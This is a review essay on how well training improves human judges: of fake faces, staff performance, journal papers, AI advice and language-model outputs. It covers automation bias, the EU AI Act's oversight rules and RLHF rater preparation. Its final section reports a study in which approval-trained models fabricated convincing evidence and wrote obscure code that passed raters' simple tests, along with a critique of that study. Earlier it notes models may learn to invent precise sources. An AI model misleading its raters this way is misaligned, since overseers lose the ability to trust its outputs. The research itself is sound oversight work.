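After training, ordinary people flagged many more fakes, but they also flagged about half of the real photographs (calculated from d′ and c). Training helped in that the fakes no longer seemed more real to them than the photographs, but they still did no better than chance at telling the two apart. Super-recognisers flagged a little over a third of the real photographs with or without training, so almost all of their improvement was in telling fakes from photographs.

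In a second experiment, new groups saw a fake and a photograph side by side and had to pick the fake, so a general tendency to answer "fake" could not affect the result. Super-recognisers were right 54% of the time without training and 64% with it. For ordinary people, the figures were 42% and 48%. Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained groups separately, so other differences between the groups may have affected the results. Trained people also took longer over each face, so some of their gain may have come from looking more carefully.

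Gray and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasted. They mention another course, by Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham, whose large effect on ordinary people lasted at least 20 days.

### Why learned cues expire

Gray and colleagues' training works only if the fakes have visible faults, and they expect its benefit to shrink as generators improve. Fakes already seem to be getting harder to spot. Untrained super-recognisers did better than chance on faces from StyleGAN2 in an earlier experiment, but were at chance on faces from its successor, StyleGAN3, in Gray and colleagues' experiment. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports on images of celebrities made with ChatGPT and DALL·E, a newer kind of generator.

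Criminals can blend photographs of two people into one passport picture that both can use. Gray and colleagues describe two attempts to train people to detect such pictures. In the first, the pictures had blurred hair and jawlines, and people who learned to look for the blurring got better at detecting them. In the second, the researchers removed the blurring and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as unusually smooth skin, and the training did not work.

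A cue is useful only while it is more common in fakes than in genuine items. Suppose odd teeth appear in 30% of generated faces and 2% of photographs. If half of all faces are generated, a face with odd teeth is fake about 94% of the time. If the next generator produces odd teeth in only 2% of faces, a face with odd teeth is fake only 50% of the time, and someone who relies on the cue will miss 98% of the fakes. Trainees would not find this out unless somebody tested them again.

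Some generators are built to remove such cues. During StyleGAN's training, one network makes faces and another tries to tell them from photographs, so the first learns to avoid whatever the second can detect. Raters can have a similar effect on a language model. If a course teaches them that vague sources are a sign of invented facts, they will mark down answers with vague sources. The model may then learn to check its facts or to invent precise sources.

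Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about false news, which also keeps changing. To update a course that teaches specific signs, researchers have to find the new signs, work out how to teach them and test the new version, whereas a course based on labelled examples needs only new examples. This is an advantage for machine-made text, because anyone can ask the latest model to write new examples. Frequent chatbot users do this all the time, which may help them keep up as models change.

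It is still unclear how long training stays useful as new models are released. Milička and colleagues used one language model and Gray and colleagues one face generator, and neither group tested its trainees on a model released after the training. Russell and colleagues' experts did well on three models and on disguised text, so their skill was not limited to one model. But all three models are now well out of date, and nobody had trained these experts, so their success is little evidence of how long the effects of a course would last.

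## Training staff appraisers and journal reviewers

AI raters often judge work that is harder to classify than a headline, which is either true or false, or a face, which is either a photograph or a fake. An answer may be accurate but badly explained, or sound in one part and misleading in another, and the rater has to score it against a standard. Managers who appraise staff and researchers who review journal articles do similar work, and psychologists and editors have tested ways to train them.

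### A shared standard for appraising staff

Managers often disagree about an employee because they have different ideas of what good work looks like. *Frame-of-reference training* tries to give them the same idea. In one version, people spend about 45 minutes learning to rate executives who play a sales manager in a meeting with a subordinate.

1. The trainer defines the qualities to rate, which here are analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and sensitivity to others.
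2. The trainer describes behaviour typical of each level. Asking for the employee's views, for example, is a sign of leadership.
3. Trainees watch a practice video of someone who does well on some qualities and badly on others, and rate what they see.
4. They discuss their ratings, and the trainer explains what score each quality should have received and why.

Researchers then show the trainees new videos and compare their ratings with those of experts. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the early experiments and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by about 0.8 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and found a gain of about 0.5. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the average effect of debiasing courses for students.

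Accuracy here means closeness to the experts' scores. In 1955, the psychologist Lee Cronbach divided it into four parts: how well a rater matches the experts' average score, their ranking of the people, their ranking of the qualities, and their view of each person's particular strengths and weaknesses. All four measures assume that the experts are right. For the videos of executives, the experts were three graduate students with about three years' experience each, who scored every video separately and then agreed on a common score. Their scores are informed opinions, which can't be checked as simply as a rater's claim that a program will run.

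Practice may matter more than the trainer's explanations. When researchers tested the parts of the training separately, practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings improved their accuracy further. The explanations made raters agree more with one another but did not make them more accurate.

The people who rated the executives were undergraduates, most of whom had never rated anyone's performance. Professionals may have less to gain from training. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training and asked them to assess trainees as they stitched and tied knots. The training had no significant effect, although a trial this small could easily have missed a moderate effect.

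### Warnings about rating errors

An older kind of course, *rater error training*, warned people about common mistakes instead of showing them what good and bad work look like. One mistake is *halo*, letting an overall impression affect every score, so that a likeable employee gets high marks for everything. Another is *leniency*, giving everyone high marks.

The warnings changed how people used the scale but did not make them more accurate. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training (closely related to frame-of-reference training), both or neither. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy. Accuracy training made people more accurate and less lenient, but adding error training to it made ratings worse. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*,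 discusses three earlier studies in which accuracy did not improve after error training and sometimes fell. The paper's explanation is that trainees had merely learned a new response habit.

In the videos of executives, the experts gave the weaker executive 2.7 out of 5 on four of the five qualities. A rater who had learned to treat similar scores as a sign of halo would probably have spread their own scores out, moving them further from the experts'.

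*Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 people, reports an average correlation of only 0.05 between accuracy and measures of rater errors, such as giving scores that are too high or too alike. A company that monitors its raters for these errors therefore learns almost nothing about whether their scores are right.

### Planted flaws at a medical journal

Unlike staff appraisers, who know which qualities to look for, journal reviewers have to find a paper's faults for themselves. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran a randomised trial of training with about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published papers about randomised trials, which let them count how many errors each reviewer missed.

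Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop, a second received a package based on the same material to study alone, and a control group got no training. The material covered what the journal's editors want from a review and how to look for faults in a randomised trial. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

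| | Control | Workshop | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major flaws found in second paper, out of 9 | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major flaws found in third paper, out of 9 | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Quality of second review, from 1 to 5 | 2.56 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Recommended rejecting second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Trained reviewers found up to one more flaw than untrained reviewers, but they still missed almost two-thirds of the flaws. Editors scored the quality of each review, and the self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the untrained group, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided would matter to an editor. About four in five trainees in each group nevertheless thought the training would improve their reviews.

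By the third paper, the difference was no longer significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for reviewers' earlier scores and for the number of comparisons, so they concluded that the benefit had disappeared. The trained groups found slightly more flaws than before, but their lead shrank because the control group improved more. By practising on the two earlier papers, the control group may have learned some of what the others had learned from the course.

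Some of the gain probably lasted. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten randomised trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 flaws and untrained ones 2.7, based on one trial with 418 reviewers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.20 to 0.90, and Cochrane rates the evidence as low-certainty. The averages appear to come from the third *BMJ* paper, since *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives 418 as the smallest number of reviewers for any of the three.

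The difference in verdicts lasted more clearly. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the control group. Rejection was the right verdict on papers this bad, but the trial included no sound papers, so training may only have made reviewers more suspicious. Counting the planted flaws they found doesn't fully rule this out, because a reviewer who makes more complaints will find more flaws by luck. Schroter and colleagues did not report how many complaints were unfounded.

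The counts may also understate what reviewers can find. A reviewer in a similar, earlier *BMJ* experiment wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more, but the editors never asked them to. If other reviewers also stopped early, the course may have worked partly by persuading people to keep listing faults rather than by helping them see more.

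Reviewers found some flaws much more often than others. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that in all three papers reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors in particular not to rely on reviewers to notice errors about the context of a study.

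### Longer courses and mentoring

Schroter and colleagues suggested that training somewhere between a one-day workshop and a year of postgraduate study might work better. They cited earlier research that linked long training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviews. But Callaham and Tercier (2007) found in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* that formal training in statistics or in appraising research did not predict the quality of 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers.

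Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, tested a course of about 18 weeks on doctoral students in Berlin. The students had 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops, in which small groups and an experienced mentor reviewed papers under consideration at the *BMJ*. Each student also reviewed one paper alone before the course and a different one afterwards. Two editors scored these reviews without knowing which were written before the course and which after.

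The average score of the 78 students who finished rose from 3.47 to 3.83 out of 5. Reviews improved for 46 students, stayed the same for 18 and got worse for 14. Rohmann and colleagues call the improvement editorially significant, but while the median gain of 0.5 is above the usual threshold of 0.4, the average gain of 0.36 is below it. There was no untrained group, so some of the gain may come from other things the students learned that semester. No one tested the students again later or counted the errors they found. Handling editors still rated only 6% of the students' reviews excellent, compared with 30% of those by the journal's own reviewers.

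A randomised trial of mentoring had a less encouraging result. Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, sent 78 American trainee neurologists five papers over about a year, each with ten planted errors. Half were supposed to discuss their reviews with a mentor. The mentored trainees agreed much more strongly that they understood research methods better (3.69 against 2.61 on a five-point scale), but they did not score significantly better on a statistics test or write significantly better reviews. Many trainees dropped out or skipped meetings, so the trial is weak evidence of what diligent mentoring could do. It does show that training can make people more confident without making them correspondingly more skilled, which may also have happened to many of the *BMJ*'s trainees.

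Newer evidence has not settled the matter. Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues (2024), in *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training*, followed 55 people through two mentored reviews each. Rohmann and colleagues report that the participants' reviews improved, but this study also compared people only with their own earlier performance. Two recent randomised trials had control groups, but they tested reminders, not courses. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, journals asked reviewers to check whether papers reported certain items, such as how a trial chose its sample size. The published papers were barely more complete as a result. Reviewers may have ignored the request, or authors may not have fixed the omissions that reviewers pointed out.

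### Agreeing with experts and finding new errors

Frame-of-reference training teaches people to apply an existing standard. The trainer has the right scores, and trainees succeed by coming close to them. People who oversee AI sometimes need to do this, for example when a company wants all its raters to mean the same thing by "helpful". But they also need to find errors that nobody has pointed out. One might expect training to help with the first task but not much with the second.

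Some standards are easy to teach. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020), the organisers noticed that many of their 52 novice reviewers had written about a paper's authors instead of the paper, and asked them to correct this. A novice can follow such an instruction without knowing anything more about the science. All the mentoring took about half as much work as the job of one meta-reviewer, who oversees other reviewers.

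The trials, however, do not clearly show that training improves agreement more than it improves error-finding. The number of flaws that *BMJ* reviewers found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. On that scale, the trained groups led by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations on the second paper, about the same as the gain that Roch and colleagues found for frame-of-reference training. They led by about 0.3 on the third. Training doesn't always improve agreement, either. Besides the trial with surgeons, Cochrane describes two small trials with people who score grant applications, one of a video course and one of individual feedback. Neither clearly made the scorers agree more. The people, tasks and delays differed too much between these studies to show which skill training improves more.

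The *BMJ* trial is also a weaker test of finding new errors than it seems. The reviewers did not know where the flaws were, but the researchers had planted them in exactly the kind of study that the course taught people to appraise. Biased randomisation, the flaw that reviewers caught most often, is a standard item in any such course. The trial is therefore evidence that a day's training helps people find familiar kinds of error in unfamiliar papers, which is near transfer. Schroter and colleagues warn against extending the result to other types of study, and they did not test whether trainees got better at noticing kinds of error that no one had taught them.

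This gap matters more for AI than for journals, because a model in training may learn to make the errors that its raters' teachers missed. Suppose a company's experts are fooled by a certain kind of polished but wrong answer. Untrained raters might disagree about such answers, which could prompt somebody to check them. Raters trained to score like the experts would all approve of them, and a manager who looked only at the raters' agreement would think the training had worked.

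## Training people who decide with AI advice

Many people now make judgements with advice from a machine. A radiologist sees a program's reading of a scan, and a rater may see an AI assistant's list of possible errors in an answer. Training has to teach people when to rely on the advice and when to reject it. Researchers studied this problem in pilots and control-room operators long before chatbots existed, and some of the clearest experiments on training come from that period.

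### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, and it leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, as when a rater marks a program down because an AI assistant flagged a correct line as a bug. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a rater approves a program containing a bug that the assistant overlooked.

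Experienced professionals also make these errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms and let them believe the suggestions came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

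People also reject sound advice. According to Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do so the most. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust from *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A course that only makes people distrustful will stop them from accepting some wrong advice, but it will also make them reject some sound advice.

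In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found both errors in the same experiment. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. For some judgements, people also saw a verdict from GPT-4, and the researchers chose the examples so that this verdict was right 80% of the time. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's other figures.

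| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70% | 74% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 66% | 76% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 21% | 13% |

Anyone who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 80%, higher than either group did. The tutors rejected more of the bad advice than the online workers did, but also more of the good advice. In both groups, d′ for distinguishing the AI's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones was about 0.4, so the tutors were warier of the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong.

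Some of this agreement wasn't deference, because people working without the AI also got about half of the same items wrong. The tutors were no better than the online workers at judging praise without the AI, so the experiment is weak evidence about real experts. Everyone had taken the same short lesson on effective praise beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether the lesson helped.

### Warnings and first-hand failures

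The simplest kind of training is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. Another kind lets them see it make some. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two with 23 engineering students who ran the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When a valve or sensor failed, an automated aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

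1. On the first day, all the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand.
2. On the second day, the experimenters introduced the aid, warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it.
3. During an hour of practice, half the students saw the aid miss two of ten faults, and the experimenters made sure they noticed. The other half saw it catch all ten.
4. In a test of 100 minutes, the aid handled most faults correctly, but it missed the tenth and the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

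| | Warned only | Warned and shown missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The warning alone barely helped most students. Those who had also seen the aid fail checked the system more often when no alarm was sounding, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault the aid missed. Each group had only about ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

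By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned had caught up. They seem to have learned about as much from one real failure as the others had learned from practice. Practice is still worthwhile where the first real failure could kill someone, but this experiment gives no evidence that it makes people better in the long run than ordinary experience with an imperfect machine does.

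Seeing the aid miss faults did not help students notice a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, the aid instead gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during practice. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning. They did not check the system any more often while the aid was silent, so the training had reduced misplaced trust only in the function that had failed.

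What trainees learned about one of the aid's two functions did not transfer to the other, even though the machine, the task and the day were the same. Bahner and colleagues consider this partly sensible, since a machine can be reliable at one job and unreliable at another. They conclude that trainees should see every function fail. A designer can arrange that for an aid with two functions, but nobody can list all the ways a language model might fail.

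### Does the lesson last?

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a larger experiment with 88 students and a similar simulator. The experimenters again warned everyone to cross-check the aid. Half the students then saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After that, it gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, then a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed this last diagnosis.

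| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No earlier failure | An earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Here, seeing a wrong diagnosis reduced commission errors as well as skipped checks. But nearly all the benefit came from students who had seen the failure only a few diagnoses earlier. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one person. The numbers are too small to show whether the effect lasted, which matters because a good AI system may give hundreds of correct answers between failures.

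Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. Most of these five seem to have looked at the information without properly taking it in. Training them to click through a checklist would not help, and a manager who monitored only whether they had opened the right screens would think they were checking carefully.

In the same year, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey was also on the team that had just found a large reduction in commission errors. The two findings are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, since the spacecraft experiments support only a reduction. But the review's conclusion is too pessimistic as a summary of what training can do.

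Seeing failures can also just make people use a machine less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool trying to draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. People could then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, and they won 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

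If the demonstrations were a good guide to the tool's future performance, the chance to use it was worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents. People adjusted their bids in the right direction, but by much less than the evidence justified. This comparison is rough because success also depended on how well people wrote their own instructions to the tool. Whether the errors had been on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference. A lower bid therefore shows more caution about the tool in general, but not that people had learned which diagrams it would get wrong.

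### Lessons about where the AI fails

Most chatbot users see a general warning that the system makes mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle plausible but false AI answers and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, a standard warning did not change how far medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another, advice about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

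More specific lessons seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which Cabrera and colleagues told people when a model tended to fail. Across three kinds of task, these people were better at verifying the model's errors and relied on it more appropriately. Like the base rates in the forecasting course, this lesson works by telling people which cases to check more closely. But Blanchard and colleagues stress that there is still little evidence of this kind.

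Two older experiments with tutorials also had mixed results. In 2022, Chiang and Yin randomly assigned people to different tutorials on machine learning before they made decisions with a model's help. Some of the tutorials led people who were good at the task to rely on the model more appropriately, but they didn't change how people who were bad at the task relied on the model. This suggests that a lesson about AI may not replace knowledge of the subject.

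In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used examples and short rules to teach people when to trust a model. The training raised accuracy by about five percentage points when people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs, but it did not clearly help them answer multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's advice. Both experiments used models that are now well out of date, and these rules may have to be rewritten for each new model.

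In a field experiment with management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested a briefing on how to use GPT-4, the best model at the time. One task was a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's ability. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used AI. The briefing did not protect people from the model's errors.

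Blanchard and colleagues classify this briefing as training in prompt engineering, or writing instructions that get better work out of a model. Such training doesn't teach people to notice when the model fails, and might even encourage them to use it where they shouldn't. The experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt that general instruction in using AI protects people from its mistakes, but it is a poor test of lessons that describe those mistakes, like Cabrera and colleagues'.

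Researchers have tried many other ways to improve reliance, such as having the AI explain its advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance directly. By their count, the interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. All but two of the experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about what would help an experienced overseer.

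### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

In the most relevant recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a much longer course. Their 20 hours of training covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

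Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received the errors.

| | Correct recommendations | Errors in three of six |
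|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and the accuracy of first-choice diagnoses by 18.3 points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the drop in those three was probably larger. It would be about 28 points for the reasoning score if the errors had no effect on the other three cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and only about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

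The trial measured the error that remained after training, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced that error. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with 60 participants, also recruited only physicians with AI training.

No group in Qazi and colleagues' trial worked without AI either. The physicians in the comparison group received correct recommendations for all six cases, which presumably raised their scores. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the other group missed out on that help, rather than because the errors harmed their decisions. Even a physician who recognised a wrong recommendation and ignored it completely would have been worse off than one who received a correct recommendation.

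The result is nevertheless a reason not to treat a certificate in AI literacy as a safeguard. The chatbot's errors made these physicians' diagnoses considerably worse, even though they knew the subject, were free to ignore the chatbot, and had spent many more hours learning about AI than most users ever will.

### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act covers training of this kind in its strictest rules, which apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

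Neither duty applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment changed the dates for Annex III systems but not the substance of the human-oversight duties.

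Article 4 covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones, and it has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and users of AI to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The 2026 negotiations reportedly weakened this requirement. Tech Jacks Solutions wrote in May, before the final adoption, that the provisional agreement replaced "ensure" with "take measures to support". Under that wording, a company would have to try to teach its staff but would not be responsible for how much they learned.

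The experiments provide little evidence that making people aware of automation bias protects them from it. All the students in the spacecraft experiments were told that the aid could fail, but in the first experiment, most of those who received only this warning overlooked the first fault the aid missed. There is better evidence for practice with an aid that sometimes fails, though it comes from small groups of students, covers only the kinds of failure they had already seen, and spans hours rather than months. No trial described here shows that a general course in AI literacy makes professionals better at rejecting wrong advice while still accepting good advice. An employer preparing for Article 26 would therefore do better to have staff spend an afternoon working with a system that has planted failures than to show them slides about automation bias.

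## Preparing the people who rate language models

AI developers prepare raters much as employers prepare staff appraisers. They explain the standard, set practice examples and check whether new raters' scores match their own. Developers have often measured how closely raters agree with researchers, but seldom whether the preparation makes raters more accurate.

### Screening, practice and feedback

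OpenAI's first raters often disagreed with its researchers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had freelancers pick the best of four outputs. When the outputs were summaries of Reddit posts, a freelancer and a researcher made the same choice only 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

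For their next project on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, prepared raters much more carefully.

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few raters and then wrote instructions.
2. New raters did paid practice on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they learned at once which summary the researchers preferred and why.
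3. The researchers kept only raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
4. During the real work, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and discuss them with raters in a chat room or on video calls. They dismissed the raters who did worst.

These raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with one another (73%). Part of the rise from 38% came from the raters choosing between two summaries instead of four, which raised the agreement expected from guessing from 25% to 50%. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100, agreement between raters and researchers still rose substantially, from 17 to 54, while agreement among researchers stayed at about 46. But OpenAI changed its hiring, practice, feedback and dismissals all at once, so it is unclear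 how much of the improvement came from training.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, relied more on selection. They hired about 40 contractors to help build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To screen candidates, they had them flag sensitive text, rank outputs and write replies to delicate requests, aiming for at least 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels. The contractors who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a group from the same suppliers who had not taken the test. The screening therefore did not make raters more consistent, although its main purpose was to find people good at noticing harmful content.

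Even perfectly trained raters are limited by their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness first in the final evaluation. A rater who followed the first instructions exactly could have rewarded a helpful but false answer.

Recent academic projects use similar steps. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) gave raters a tutorial and required them to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already marked. The researchers checked the raters' work after every batch and had other people redo about 360 responses. *MedMeta* (2026) gave raters practice examples with the correct scores and the reasons for them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) selected 50 of the 230 people who took its qualifying test. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a test of whether AI can reproduce research on language models,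 used 30 specialists chosen for qualifications such as a doctorate or papers at leading conferences. Quizzes and entry requirements select people who are already good at the task, so good work from these raters doesn't show that the preparation taught them anything.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes at least three levels of preparation that Google DeepMind has used. Online workers took a short tutorial and had to get every quiz question right before they could check facts. Another group worked through a much longer tutorial with many examples, then wrote fact-checks for an AI to imitate. A third group had special training in fact-checking, and the researchers treated the majority verdict of three of its members as the truth.

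### Agreement is not accuracy

A rater who agrees with the researchers is accurate only if the researchers are right. If one summary in each of Stiennon and colleagues' pairs really was better, then whenever two researchers disagreed, one of them was wrong. They disagreed 27% of the time, so their average error rate would have been at least 13.5%. It could have been much higher, because people can also agree on a wrong answer. A rater who learned to match them perfectly would have copied all their mistakes, and frame-of-reference training for managers has the same weakness.

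Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. They may have corrected each other's mistakes, or they may have deferred to the more persuasive colleague. Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model. A low agreement rate is therefore a poor reason to assume that someone's ratings are useless.

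For some questions, such as which of two jokes is funnier, agreement may be the best available measure. But whether a program works or a claim is true does not depend on anyone's opinion, so in those cases a company needs test questions with independently established answers.

### A model that learns what its raters miss

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how raters' errors on two tasks with known answers changed as a model was trained for approval.

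- In the reading task, 35 people saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- In the programming task, 10 students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct. They could run it on test cases of their own.

Wen and colleagues had already screened the raters by giving candidates ten practice items and dropping those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. This reduced the first group from 45 to 35 and the second from 20 to 10.

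The researchers then trained the models on rewards meant to resemble human approval. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers and another based on the votes of chatbot users. For programming, they had noticed that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Raters judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

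| Task and reward | Raters' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but raters approved of them more often. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't getting lazy.

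In the reading task, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, they wrote code that was hard to read but passed simple tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote, but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters easily found its error because the code was clearly laid out.

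### Bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the code may explain much of this result. The software cut off long inputs, so the models often lacked information they needed to find the right answer. A model in that position can still earn reward by being persuasive. In programming, the bug affected about 35% of the prompts.

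Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the reward based on chatbot users' votes. When they fixed the bugs and used a newer model, training appeared to make the model much more accurate instead of more misleading. They did not rerun the other two versions.

This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models. Even so, raters who had passed a selection test approved many more wrong answers from the later models. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general point that training a model on human feedback gives it an incentive to mislead people.

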